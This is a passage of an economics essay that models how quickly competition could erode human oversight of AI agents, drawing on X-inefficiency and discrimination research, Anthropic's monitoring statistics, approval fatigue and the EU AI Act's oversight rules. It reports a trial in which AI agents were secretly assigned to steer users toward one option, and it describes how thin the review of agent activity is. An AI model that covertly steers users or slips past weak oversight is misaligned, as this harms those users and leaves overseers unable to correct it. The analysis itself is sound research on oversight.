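The length of the delay depends on how a firm gets the new method. If a company builds its own AI agents and learns over several years which checks it can safely drop, that knowledge is as hard to copy as Bessen's software. But if a supplier releases an agent that rarely needs a reviewer, every customer can have it in the same week, and dropping the approval step may take one change in the settings. A supplier could slow this by making approval the default.

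The remaining obstacles would then lie inside each customer. In the Eurobarometer survey, 50 percent of companies named high costs as a barrier to using AI, 49 percent legal uncertainty and 48 percent a lack of expertise. Firms overcome a lack of expertise one at a time, which spreads the change over years. But a single law or court ruling could settle the legal uncertainty for all of them at once, by either requiring human review or making clear that it isn't required.

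## How do firms survive with costs they could avoid?

Firms can be slow to copy a better method because they do not know about it or cannot get it. But many firms spend more than they need to even given the knowledge and equipment they already have. Economists disagree about why this happens and how long such firms last once competition increases.

### Slack and X-inefficiency

Slack is whatever resources a firm has beyond what its current output requires, such as spare staff or generous budgets. The idea comes from Richard Cyert and James March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They thought slack builds up in good years, when nobody has much reason to refuse a request for money, and that firms get through bad years partly by cutting it. A firm with lasting profits can therefore keep slack for a long time.

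X-inefficiency is output lost because people in a firm do not work at the lowest cost. Leibenstein (1966) introduced the concept in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"*. At the time, economists measured the harm from monopoly by the sales lost to high prices, and they put that harm at about 0.1 percent of national income or less. Leibenstein pointed out that if monopolists ran a third of all industries, costs 0.3 percent higher than necessary in those industries would do as much harm.

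The evidence suggested that avoidable costs were far larger. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, had sent experts to factories in countries such as India, Thailand and Israel. The experts rearranged machines, changed work methods and tied pay to results, mostly without buying new equipment. Labor cost per unit often fell by more than 25 percent. Savings ranged from 5 percent at a Thai cigarette maker to 83 percent for one operation in Indian engineering firms. But when experts returned to some of the factories in India and Pakistan a year or more later, the managers had gone back to their old methods.

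Leibenstein acknowledged that these factories might not be typical. A more careful British study of 600 consulting jobs found that productivity rose by 53 percent on average and that clients earned a return of about 200 percent on the fees. But the firms that hire consultants are probably the ones with the most to gain.

Leibenstein also explained how a whole industry can settle above its lowest possible cost. Managers react to their rivals' costs, so each firm's cost depends on last year's industry average. Suppose every firm could make a unit for $70, but each firm's cost is $40 plus half of last year's average. If the average starts at $100, it falls to $90, then $85, and eventually settles at $80. Every firm's cost then matches its rivals', so managers feel no pressure to cut the remaining $10.

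Now suppose one firm with a fifth of the market cuts its cost to $70 and stays there. The average settles at about $76.70, and the other firms' cost falls to about $78.30 without any of them going out of business. They still spend about $8.30 more per unit than they need to. If market shares don't change, one efficient rival removes only a small part of the avoidable cost.

### Are avoidable costs really waste?

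Leibenstein's article led to a long dispute, which Perelman (2011) describes in *Retrospectives*. The best-known critic, George Stigler, argued in *The Xistence of X-Efficiency* (1976) that people try to satisfy all their wants, and output is only one of them. If a manager lets the staff go home early, the firm loses output but the staff gain leisure, so nothing is wasted. Stigler attributed other apparent inefficiency to ignorance, and argued that learning a better method costs money too.

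According to *X-efficiency* (Mefford, 2017), defenders of the standard theory also argue that selection soon removes those who often put other goals ahead of economic ones.

Ignorance cannot explain all the evidence, because the managers in India and Pakistan already knew the better methods when they gave them up. The claim that avoidable costs serve other goals is harder to refute, since almost any cost benefits somebody, but it doesn't predict which costs will last. An owner who unknowingly pays for the staff's leisure is also in a different position from one who chooses to. Mefford adds that barriers to entry, access to finance and inertia often protect inefficient firms from more productive rivals.

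A cost reduces a firm's profit by the same amount whether it is waste or serves a goal. The difference may matter when money is short, because managers will probably drop waste as soon as they find it, whereas somebody will defend a cost that serves a goal.

### Productivity gaps and competition

Chad Syverson's review *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) reports that in the average narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much as a plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. These gaps persist, with a yearly λ of about 0.6 to 0.8, so half of a lead is left after roughly one and a half to three years. Some of the gap comes from differences in prices or in the quality of workers and machines, so not all of it is avoidable cost.

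An earlier study by Syverson links the productivity gaps to competition. Ready-mixed concrete hardens quickly, so plants can sell only to nearby customers. Builders have more plants to choose from where construction is denser. Plants in those markets were more productive on average and differed less in productivity, mostly because the least productive ones could not survive.

Stephen Nickell's *Competition and Corporate Performance* (1996) studied about 670 British companies. Productivity grew faster at companies with more competitors or lower profits above the cost of capital. It grew about 4 percentage points a year faster at a company facing strong competition (the 80th percentile) than at one facing weak competition (the 20th). Over ten years that would add up to almost 50 percent, which seems too much to last. Part of the estimate may reflect weaker firms catching up.

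Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen measured management directly in *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (2007). Their interviewers telephoned managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany, and scored 18 practices, such as how the firm tracks its output, from 1 to 5. The managers did not know the interviewers were scoring them. Firms with higher scores were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive. Weak competition, together with the custom of handing a family firm to the eldest son, accounted for about half of the long tail of badly managed firms.

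Because interviews cannot show that better management causes better results, Bloom and other colleagues ran an experiment with large Indian textile firms, giving free consulting to randomly chosen plants. Productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year. When the researchers returned in 2017, about nine years after the experiment began, the plants had dropped about half of the new practices. The productivity gain supports Stigler's point about ignorance, since the owners had not known how much they could improve. The plants' later abandonment of the practices is closer to what Leibenstein described.

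Studies of banks give some idea of how fast competition reduces avoidable costs. Frantz (2018), in *Harvey Leibenstein, and an anomaly called X-Efficiency*, reviews part of a literature of about 300 studies. The studies score each firm against the best performers in the sample. A firm with the average score, about 0.8, could produce the same output with about 20 percent fewer inputs. The table shows how scores changed in three countries that opened their banking markets.

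| Banks | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Greek banks, 1993 and 2005 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Spanish savings banks, 1985 and 1995 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Spanish commercial banks, 1985 and 1995 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Chinese banks, before and after a 1995 law | 0.78 | 0.81 |

At these rates, half of the avoidable cost disappeared in about six years in Greece and in about twelve years at the Spanish commercial banks. But the scores depend heavily on the method. Another study that Frantz cites gives Spanish banks an average score of 0.93 for 1986 to 2002, which would leave them with little cost to cut. A bank's score can also rise because the best banks got worse. Frantz is a proponent of the theory, and nearly all of the studies in the review support it.

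### Discrimination as a costly practice

Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) describes the closest historical parallel to a firm that keeps a costly practice by choice. Becker argued that an employer with a "taste for discrimination" gives up profit to indulge it. Suppose a firm needs 100 workers. Men cost $50,000 a year and equally productive women cost $46,000, because other employers discriminate too. A firm that hires only men pays $400,000 a year more than a firm that hires only women. If it has assets of $20 million, it gives up profit equal to 2 percent of its assets each year.

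Competition should therefore favor firms that do not discriminate. The economist Kenneth Arrow concluded that in the long run only the least discriminatory firms would survive. But the cost of discriminating depends on the wage gap between men and women, which narrows as unprejudiced firms grow, hire more women, and bid up their wages. If the gap closes completely, a firm that hires only men pays nothing extra and can continue to do so indefinitely.

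Economists tested the prediction using the deregulation of American banking. Until the 1970s, only twelve states let banks open branches freely throughout the state. The others lifted their restrictions at different times over the next 25 years. *The Division of Spoils* (Black and Strahan, 2001) compared bank employees' wages with those of other workers before and after each state lifted its restrictions. Men's wages in banking fell by about 12 percent and women's by 3 percent, so women's pay rose by about 10 percent relative to men's. *Investigating the link between competition and discrimination* (Black, 1999) found that women's share of managerial jobs in banking also rose, by about 4 percentage points.

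This is good evidence that competition reduced a costly practice. States deregulated at different times, so a national change in attitudes cannot easily explain it. But men's wages may have been high because male bank employees had more bargaining power, rather than because of prejudice. Williams (2015), in *Firm-level determinants of wages and productivity*, treats the result as a test of whether firms share extra profits with their workers. She describes a similar case in trucking, where a union had captured an estimated 65 to 76 percent of the industry's extra profits, and the wage premium for union members shrank after deregulation.

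Foreign competition had a smaller effect. Black and Elizabeth Brainerd compared American manufacturing industries dominated by a few firms with industries that were already competitive. If imports reduced discrimination, women's relative pay should have risen more in the concentrated industries, and it did. The rise in imports there explains about a quarter of the fall in the manufacturing pay gap from 1977 to 1994 (about 0.034 of 0.14 log points). Over the same years, trade as a whole lowered women's relative wages, probably for reasons other than discrimination.

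*Bank Deregulation and Racial Inequality in America* (Levine, Rubinstein and Levkov, 2014) studies how the same banking reforms affected black workers. Deregulation made it easier for new firms of all kinds to enter, and black workers' relative wages rose.

### Did the firms change or fail?

Wages across an industry can change because employers change their behavior or because other employers replace them. Researchers have to follow individual firms to tell the two causes apart.

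In *Competition and Gender Prejudice*, Weber and Zulehner (2010 working paper, published in a journal in 2014) followed 29,935 Austrian start-ups founded between 1978 and 2003. They could not observe prejudice, so they used the share of women among a firm's employees, relative to its industry average, as a proxy. Firms in the lowest quarter closed at a rate about 20 percent higher than firms in the middle, which Weber and Zulehner translate into closing about 18 months earlier. Firms with unusually many women did no better than those in the middle.

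A 20 percent higher closure rate removes firms slowly. About 26 percent of the start-ups closed during the study, and the records cover an average of 8.7 years per firm, which implies that about 3 percent closed each year. The rate for the lowest quarter would then be about 3.6 percent. After ten years, 70 percent of those firms would still be open, compared with 74 percent of the firms in the middle. If only closures changed the number of firms, the ratio of firms in the lowest quarter to firms in the middle would take about 115 years to halve.

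Weber and Zulehner also found that, among firms that lasted at least five years, those that started with the fewest women increased their share of women the most. Some of that increase probably happened by chance, since a firm with 11 employees, the average in the sample, can easily start with unusually few women and look more ordinary later. Firms that closed may also have hired few women for reasons other than prejudice, including chance. The link between few women and early closure was stronger among larger firms, where chance has less effect on the share of women.

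Meanwhile, prejudiced employers kept entering the market. Weber and Zulehner's model predicts that such entry can sustain a pay gap even if competition removes the most prejudiced firms. Austria's pay gap was about 25 percent in 1983 and still about 23 percent in 1997.

Pager (2016), in *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?*, measured discrimination directly. In 2004, teams of three young men, one black, one white and one Latino, applied in person for jobs at 170 New York businesses. The men were matched on age, appearance and manner, and carried equivalent invented résumés. White applicants got a callback or an offer 31 percent of the time, Latino applicants 25 percent and black applicants 15 percent. Six years later, Pager looked up 139 of the employers in a business database.

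| Evidence of discrimination in 2004 | Employers | Out of business by 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 33 | 12 (36%) |
| No | 106 | 18 (17%) |

These figures imply that about 7 percent of the employers that discriminated closed each year, compared with 3 percent of the others. At those rates, half of the first group would have closed in 9 years and half of the second in 22. This is much faster than in Austria, but the estimate is based on only 12 closures. The odds of closing were 2.8 times as high for employers that discriminated, with a margin of error from about 1.2 to 6.7. Differences in size, sales and industry did not explain the gap.

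The period also included the financial crisis, which probably closed weak firms sooner than usual. Pager warns that discrimination may not have caused the closures, since employers who hire on a "gut feeling" may also make poor decisions about money. The test also misclassifies some employers, because one with a single opening who chose fairly among the three applicants would often have picked someone who was not black. Such errors make the two groups look more alike, so the true difference could be larger than the measured one.

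Firms can also lose profit by discriminating and still stay in the market. Pager describes a study of American manufacturing plants by Judith Hellerstein, David Neumark and Kenneth Troske. Plants that employed more women were more profitable, especially if they had market power, as Becker's theory predicts. But over five years, the researchers found no sign that plants employing fewer women grew more slowly or changed owners more often. Five years may have been too short for the effects of market selection to show.

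These studies suggest that competition reduced discrimination more by changing what firms did than by closing them. Most of the New York employers that discriminated were still open after six years and a severe recession, and in Austria the difference in closure rates was small. The share of women among bank managers rose while banking's share of employment did not fall significantly, but Black and Strahan's wage data cannot show whether existing banks promoted more women or new banks hired them.

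Pager notes that researchers credit employment law and changing racial attitudes, as well as competition, for the decline in discrimination. A firm that stopped discriminating may have feared a lawsuit more than a cheaper rival. The deregulation studies best separate the effect of competition from the other causes, because employment law and attitudes changed nationwide while banking rules changed state by state.

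The cost of discrimination is also hard to see, since budgets don't list it and a prejudiced employer may believe that the preferred workers are better. Managers can look up what they spend on salaries for people who review AI systems, so they would probably notice the cost of human oversight sooner.

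## How fast would competition remove costly human oversight?

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict oversight of AI to lose out to those that don't, but they do not say how long this would take. Hendrycks's story begins inside a single firm, where people at first check the output of AI systems carefully. After months or years in which nothing needs correcting, the firm removes the checks "in the name of efficiency", and firms with weaker AI systems copy stronger ones.

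A newer version of the prediction includes dates. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) argue that competition will drive the companies developing the most advanced AI to hand over their research to AI agents. The agents would take over the work first, then the review of that work, and finally the decisions. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the companies expect this handover in 2027 or 2028.

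These accounts combine five processes:

- Selection: firms without oversight grow faster, though no firm changes its methods.
- Imitation: firms copy rivals that have dropped oversight.
- Managers' own choice: a firm drops oversight to save money or time, whatever its rivals do.
- Takeover: a buyer ends the practice at the firm it buys.
- New entrants: firms start up without oversight and take business from older ones.

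### How long selection takes

Suppose an industry has two kinds of firm that are alike except that one kind pays for human oversight. Let x be the share of the industry's assets that belongs to firms with oversight. Let Δ be the gap in profit rate between the two kinds, which here equals the oversight cost. Let g be the extra growth that a firm gets from each extra point of profit. The replicator equation then becomes

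dx/dt = −gΔx(1 − x)

*Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) uses an equation of the same form for two kinds of trader.

The solution is simplest in terms of the odds, x/(1 − x), which shrink at the constant rate gΔ. If the share falls from 90 percent to 10 percent, the odds fall from 9 to 1/9, which is a factor of 81. The time this takes is

T = ln 81 / (gΔ) = 4.39 / (gΔ)

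If firms reinvest all their profits and raise no other money, an extra point of profit adds a point of growth, so g is 1. If they pay out half their profits to shareholders, g is 0.5. It can exceed 1 if investors put new money into the more profitable firms. The table shows how many years the fall from 90 to 10 percent takes.

| Oversight cost (Δ), share of assets | g = 0.25 | g = 0.5 | g = 1 | g = 3 |
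|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,758 | 879 | 439 | 146 |
| 2% | 879 | 439 | 220 | 73 |
| 5% | 352 | 176 | 88 | 29 |
| 10% | 176 | 88 | 44 | 15 |
| 20% | 88 | 44 | 22 | 7 |

The low values of g are probably closer to the historical record, since economists have found little evidence that company data follow the replicator equation. If oversight costs 2 percent of assets a year and g is 1, the share of firms with oversight would still be 86 percent after 20 years. For selection alone to reduce the share to 10 percent in five years, gΔ would have to be 0.88, so with a g of 1, oversight would have to cost 88 percent of a firm's assets every year.

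The cost of oversight may also grow as AI improves. If it starts at 2 percent of assets and rises by 2 percentage points a year, the fall takes about 20 years when g is 1. By then oversight would cost 42 percent of assets a year, which few firms could afford for long.

The formula leaves out bankruptcy, which matters when the cost is high. Suppose competition keeps the industry's average profit rate at 9 percent and oversight costs 20 points. While 90 percent of the industry has oversight, the price covers most of the cost, so firms with oversight earn 7 percent and the others earn 27 percent. As firms without oversight grow, the price falls. Firms with oversight lose money once their share of the industry is below 55 percent, which takes about ten years with a g of 1, and some would then close sooner than the formula implies. If oversight cost 2 points, firms with it would never earn less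 than 7 percent.

### The other four processes

Takeovers, new entrants and managers' own choices can remove oversight even without differences in firms' growth. If a fixed fraction h of the remaining firms with oversight loses it each year, their share falls from 90 to 10 percent in (ln 9)/h, or about 2.2/h, years. Earlier research gives a rough idea of h.

About 7 percent of listed North American companies disappear each year, mostly through takeovers. In American manufacturing, new entrants captured about 10 percent of the market over five years. Indian textile plants dropped about half of their new management practices within some nine years, which may indicate how fast managers abandon a practice by choice. Those practices had raised productivity, so managers may be quicker to drop one that costs them money, such as human oversight.

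Imitation follows the same kind of equation as selection, because firms can copy a rival that has dropped oversight only if such rivals exist. In the table, each firm with oversight looks at one randomly chosen rival a year and, if that rival has no oversight, copies it half the time. The one-half rate is invented.

| Process | Assumption | Years from 90% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Oversight costs 2% of assets, g = 1 | 220 |
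| New entrants | None has oversight, and they take 10% of the market every five years | 104 |
| Takeover | 7% of firms a year, and every buyer drops oversight | 31 |
| Managers' own choice | Half of firms drop it within nine years | 29 |
| Imitation | One comparison a year, copied half the time | 9 |

The first four processes together would take about 12 years to remove oversight, and adding imitation would shorten that to about 5. These estimates are on the fast side, because some buyers and new firms would have oversight, and firms might copy a rival that adds reviewers. The ranking of the processes by speed is more informative than the exact times. Selection, the process that studies of profits bear on most directly, is the slowest of the five when oversight has a moderate cost.

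### Why λ is not a removal rate

λ is often around 0.5, which means that half of a temporary profit gap disappears within a year. This doesn't show that competition would remove a costly practice as quickly, because a firm's profits can return to normal whether or not the practice survives.

Suppose ten firms each have $100 million of assets, spend $2 million a year on oversight and earn 9 percent. One of them drops oversight and earns 11 percent, which is 1.8 points above the new average. In one case, the other nine drop it too, and competition lowers the price until all ten earn 9 percent again. In the other case, the firm has an accident, rehires its reviewers and earns 9 percent again. Its abnormal profit falls from 1.8 points to zero in both cases, so both add the same evidence about λ, even though no firm has oversight at the end of the first case and all ten have it at the end of the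 second.

When all rivals bear a cost, they can also pass it on in their prices, with no effect on abnormal profits. If all the firms in an industry dismissed their reviewers in the same year, the price would fall and their profit rates might hardly change, so a study of those profits could not detect the dismissals.

A high λ also doesn't show that oversight is protected. Profits may fade slowly because a patent keeps competitors out, but the patent holder's managers can still dismiss the reviewers at any time.

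### Does a lasting lead protect oversight?

The profit record is more comforting about p, the level at which a firm's profits settle. Many firms stay several points above the norm for decades, so they could pay for oversight and still earn more than most of their rivals.

When oversight has a moderate cost, which practice wins in an industry with only a few firms depends largely on which practice the best firm happens to have. Vanneste's averages implied that lasting differences between businesses have a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. If the lasting advantages of two rivals vary by that much and one of them also pays 2 points for oversight, the firm with oversight would still be more profitable in about 38 percent of such pairs. If oversight cost 20 points, that firm would be more profitable in fewer than 1 pair in 700.

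But selection also needs growth gaps between firms to last. Suppose firms without oversight grew 2 points a year faster than firms with it, but the gap halved every year. Their extra growth would add up to only 4 points (2 + 1 + 0.5 and so on), and the share of the industry with oversight would fall from 90 percent to 89.6 percent and stay there. If the gap never closed, almost all oversight would eventually disappear. The yearly cost of reviewers does not fade by itself, so selection can act on it, however slowly.

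A lead also lets managers pay for oversight, but it gives them no reason to. In Hendrycks's story, a firm that isn't losing money removes the checks because they no longer seem necessary, and a very profitable firm could do the same. Shareholders of a firm earning 15 percent would generally still prefer 17 percent. Cyert and March's idea of slack suggests that profitable firms are less eager to cut such spending, so a lead probably delays the removal of oversight, but managers don't need pressure from rivals to remove it.

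### What does human review cost beside AI?

The best evidence comes from software development, because AI agents already write much of the code and developers have long reviewed each other's work. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) cites research showing that developers at large organizations spend 10 to 15 percent of their working hours on review. Developers often wait more than a day for useful comments on a change.

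The cost of review as a share of assets depends on the business. Suppose a software company has $100 million of assets and 200 developers who each cost $200,000 a year. Review then costs $4 million to $6 million a year, or 4 to 6 percent of assets. A manufacturer with the same assets and ten developers would spend 0.2 to 0.3 percent.

AI raises the cost of oversight because it produces more to review. According to *Agentic Code Review*, developers with AI generate roughly four times as much code but deliver only about a tenth more value, and part of that gain may exist only because stronger developers use AI more. If review time grew in proportion to the code, review would take 40 to 60 percent of developers' hours. At the software company this would cost 16 to 24 percent of assets, which is near the bottom row of the selection table. Most firms would probably read the code less carefully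 instead.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. By August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical employees half their working week.

The delay from human review may cost more than the reviewers' salaries. Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computing, the parts of a process that don't speed up limit how fast the whole can get. If a project takes 90 hours of work and 10 hours of human review, for example, speeding up only the work can't bring the total below 10 hours.

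| Speed of the work | Hours with review | Hours without review | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 90 | 1.1 |
| 10 times faster | 19 | 9 | 2.1 |
| 100 times faster | 10.9 | 0.9 | 12 |

The review takes 10 hours in every row, but the advantage of skipping it grows from about 10% to a factor of 12. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company ran into this problem when human code review became a bottleneck. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic cautions that lines of code overstate the productivity gain.

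Reports differ on what a widely quoted figure about waiting measures. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as finding that Claude sessions are around 80 percent idle, waiting for human input. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026), an article in Fortune, instead says that 80 percent of session *delays* come from agents waiting for people. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein 2026) points out that the Anthropic study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent uses little computing power, whereas an idle employee still draws a salary. Waiting is an oversight cost only if the work would have been worth more had it been finished sooner.

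Speed is very valuable in some markets. Pistillo and colleagues quote a leading AI company's expectation that an early advantage could grow into a lasting lead once AI models help build their successors. But a firm that updates its payroll software twice a year would lose almost nothing by waiting a day for a reviewer.

Oversight also has benefits, which reduce its net cost. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. If the same were true of review at work, firms would be paying for worse results. But according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most empirical research on oversight consists of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, so it provides little evidence of how much reviewers contribute in a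 company.

Monperrus goes further and argues that mandatory human review of routine code is no longer worthwhile. The paper reports no new experiment and relies on earlier findings, including Microsoft's finding that human reviewers rarely catch deep errors in logic. Monperrus also acknowledges that a model may miss the kinds of mistake it tends to make itself, which is a danger when the same family of models writes and reviews the code. Anthropic reports that an automated reviewer reading every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. That is a substantial gain over the review process that let those bugs through, but the automated reviewer would have missed the other two-thirds, and the figure leaves out bugs that human reviewers had already caught.

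### Are firms keeping their reviewers?

AI developers have already automated much of their monitoring. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that staff review less than 0.01 percent of internal AI agent activity. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of them. AI agents led 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to the company's own ratings on an automation scale that independent researchers proposed.

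The 0.01 percent figure measures how often staff check the records of agents' activity for misbehavior. It leaves out the supervision employees do while working with an agent, answering its questions and correcting its course. If agents do spend most of their sessions waiting for people, employees still do a lot of this supervision. People also still set the broad direction of research and decide whether to release a model. Anthropic is considering a rule that would require human approval for certain decisions, but has not said which ones.

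Companies in other industries have not automated their decisions to this extent, as the European survey figures on full automation suggested, but they may still lose reviewers gradually. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports that people interviewed at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. These companies are Anthropic's customers, so they are probably further along in adopting AI than most. If a firm stops replacing reviewers who leave, and 15 percent leave each year, half of them are gone in a little over four years without anyone deciding to end oversight.

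Cuts in hiring can also make it harder to return to oversight later, because a firm that wants its reviewers back after five years may find few people able to do the work. Anthropic now hires for a smaller share of junior technical jobs, and juniors would normally become the experienced reviewers. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace, even before it does.

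Oversight can also weaken even when firms keep their reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions stop paying attention to what they approve. Experienced developers take shortcuts too, such as assuming code is correct if it passes its tests. With less practice, reviewers also lose the skills they need to spot mistakes. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents were secretly assigned to favor one option, and the people using them chose that option 86 percent of the time.

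The remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose, such as rotating reviewers, training them and building pauses into the software, all take money or time. Competition could therefore remove effective oversight while firms keep the job titles. A survey that asks firms whether a person approves the AI system's decisions would miss this, and so would a calculation that treats oversight as something a firm either has or lacks.

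### Laws that require human oversight

A law can stop competition from removing oversight by making every rival pay for it. Firms then pass the cost on in their prices, and Δ, the gap between firms with and without oversight, is close to zero.

The European Union's AI Act is the main example. It requires effective human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, guard against trusting it too much, and intervene or override the system.

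These rules are not yet in force. Most of the Act has applied since August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed the high-risk rules through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists in its Annex III, such as hiring | December 2, 2027 |
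| AI built into products that other EU laws regulate (Annex I) | August 2, 2028 |

The delay happened partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European Commission requested them in 2023 from the standards bodies, which missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management.

In the legal commentary *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels has mostly gained time. Raposo thinks the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and objects that the burden remains. The oversight duty therefore remains in law. A firm that dismissed the reviewers of its hiring software at the end of 2026 would have to rebuild the team within a year, which is a reason to keep them.

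But the duty covers only high-risk uses, so it does not stop a software company from dropping review of ordinary code. Firms that it does cover can still compete over how cheaply they comply. Suppose effective oversight costs 5 percent of assets, and paying an employee to approve everything without checking costs 1 percent. Unless regulators can tell the two apart, the law reduces the cost gap between careful and careless firms only from 5 points to 4. *READY or Not* warns that mandatory oversight can give false assurance when reviewers can't do the checking.

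The law is weaker for AI companies' own research. According to Pistillo and colleagues, existing and proposed laws mostly don't even require these companies to disclose how much of their research they have handed to AI agents. The companies publish such figures voluntarily and measure them in different ways.

### What would make removal faster than in the past?

An oversight cost of 20 percent of assets would be more than four times the standard deviation of lasting differences in profitability between businesses. For costs to become that large across many industries, AI would have to do most of the work, and customers would have to pay for speed or buy from whoever is cheapest. Signs of this would include AI agents doing as well alone as with human reviewers in ordinary company work, and prices falling toward the cost of unreviewed work. If prices fell this way, a firm that kept the review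 in the example with 90 hours of work and 10 of review would struggle to cover its costs at any growth rate.

Taxes and employment rules widen the cost gap between human and automated reviewers. Kulveit and colleagues note that employers pay social security contributions and must follow safety and minimum wage rules for people, while AI systems have few equivalent costs.

Investors could speed up selection by raising g. Kulveit and colleagues expect them to favor AI-driven companies because such companies can expand without hiring and training people. In the selection table, raising g from 1 to 3 cuts the time for a 20-point cost from 22 years to 7. If investors are having this effect, firms with few reviewers should raise much more outside money than equally profitable rivals.

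Imitation could become much faster because suppliers now sell a replacement for the human check. In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both described features for their coding agents in which an AI classifier checks whether each action is safe, so users no longer have to approve every one. Users can change what the classifier blocks, and the companies caution that it does not guarantee security. More than one in five code reviews on the code-hosting site GitHub now involve an agent, though in some of these the agent probably assists a human reviewer.

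Other forces could slow or reverse the trend. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that reinforces the loss of human influence. In their scenario, society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, but new technologies have usually provoked conflict, regulation and organized resistance. This is a fair objection to treating the outcome as certain. However, Jedlička doesn't estimate how strong the opposition would be, and opposition that takes a decade to produce a law would come too late if imitation takes five years.

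Accidents could bring human reviewers back quickly, but only if they are frequent or public enough for other firms to notice. Suppose a firm without oversight has a 2 percent chance each year of an accident that costs as much as all of its assets. On average, accidents would then cost 2 percent of assets a year, as much as oversight did in the earlier examples, so dropping oversight gains nothing. Yet 82 percent of the firms that drop it would go ten years without an accident. During those years they would report higher profits than rivals that kept oversight, and other firms would copy them.
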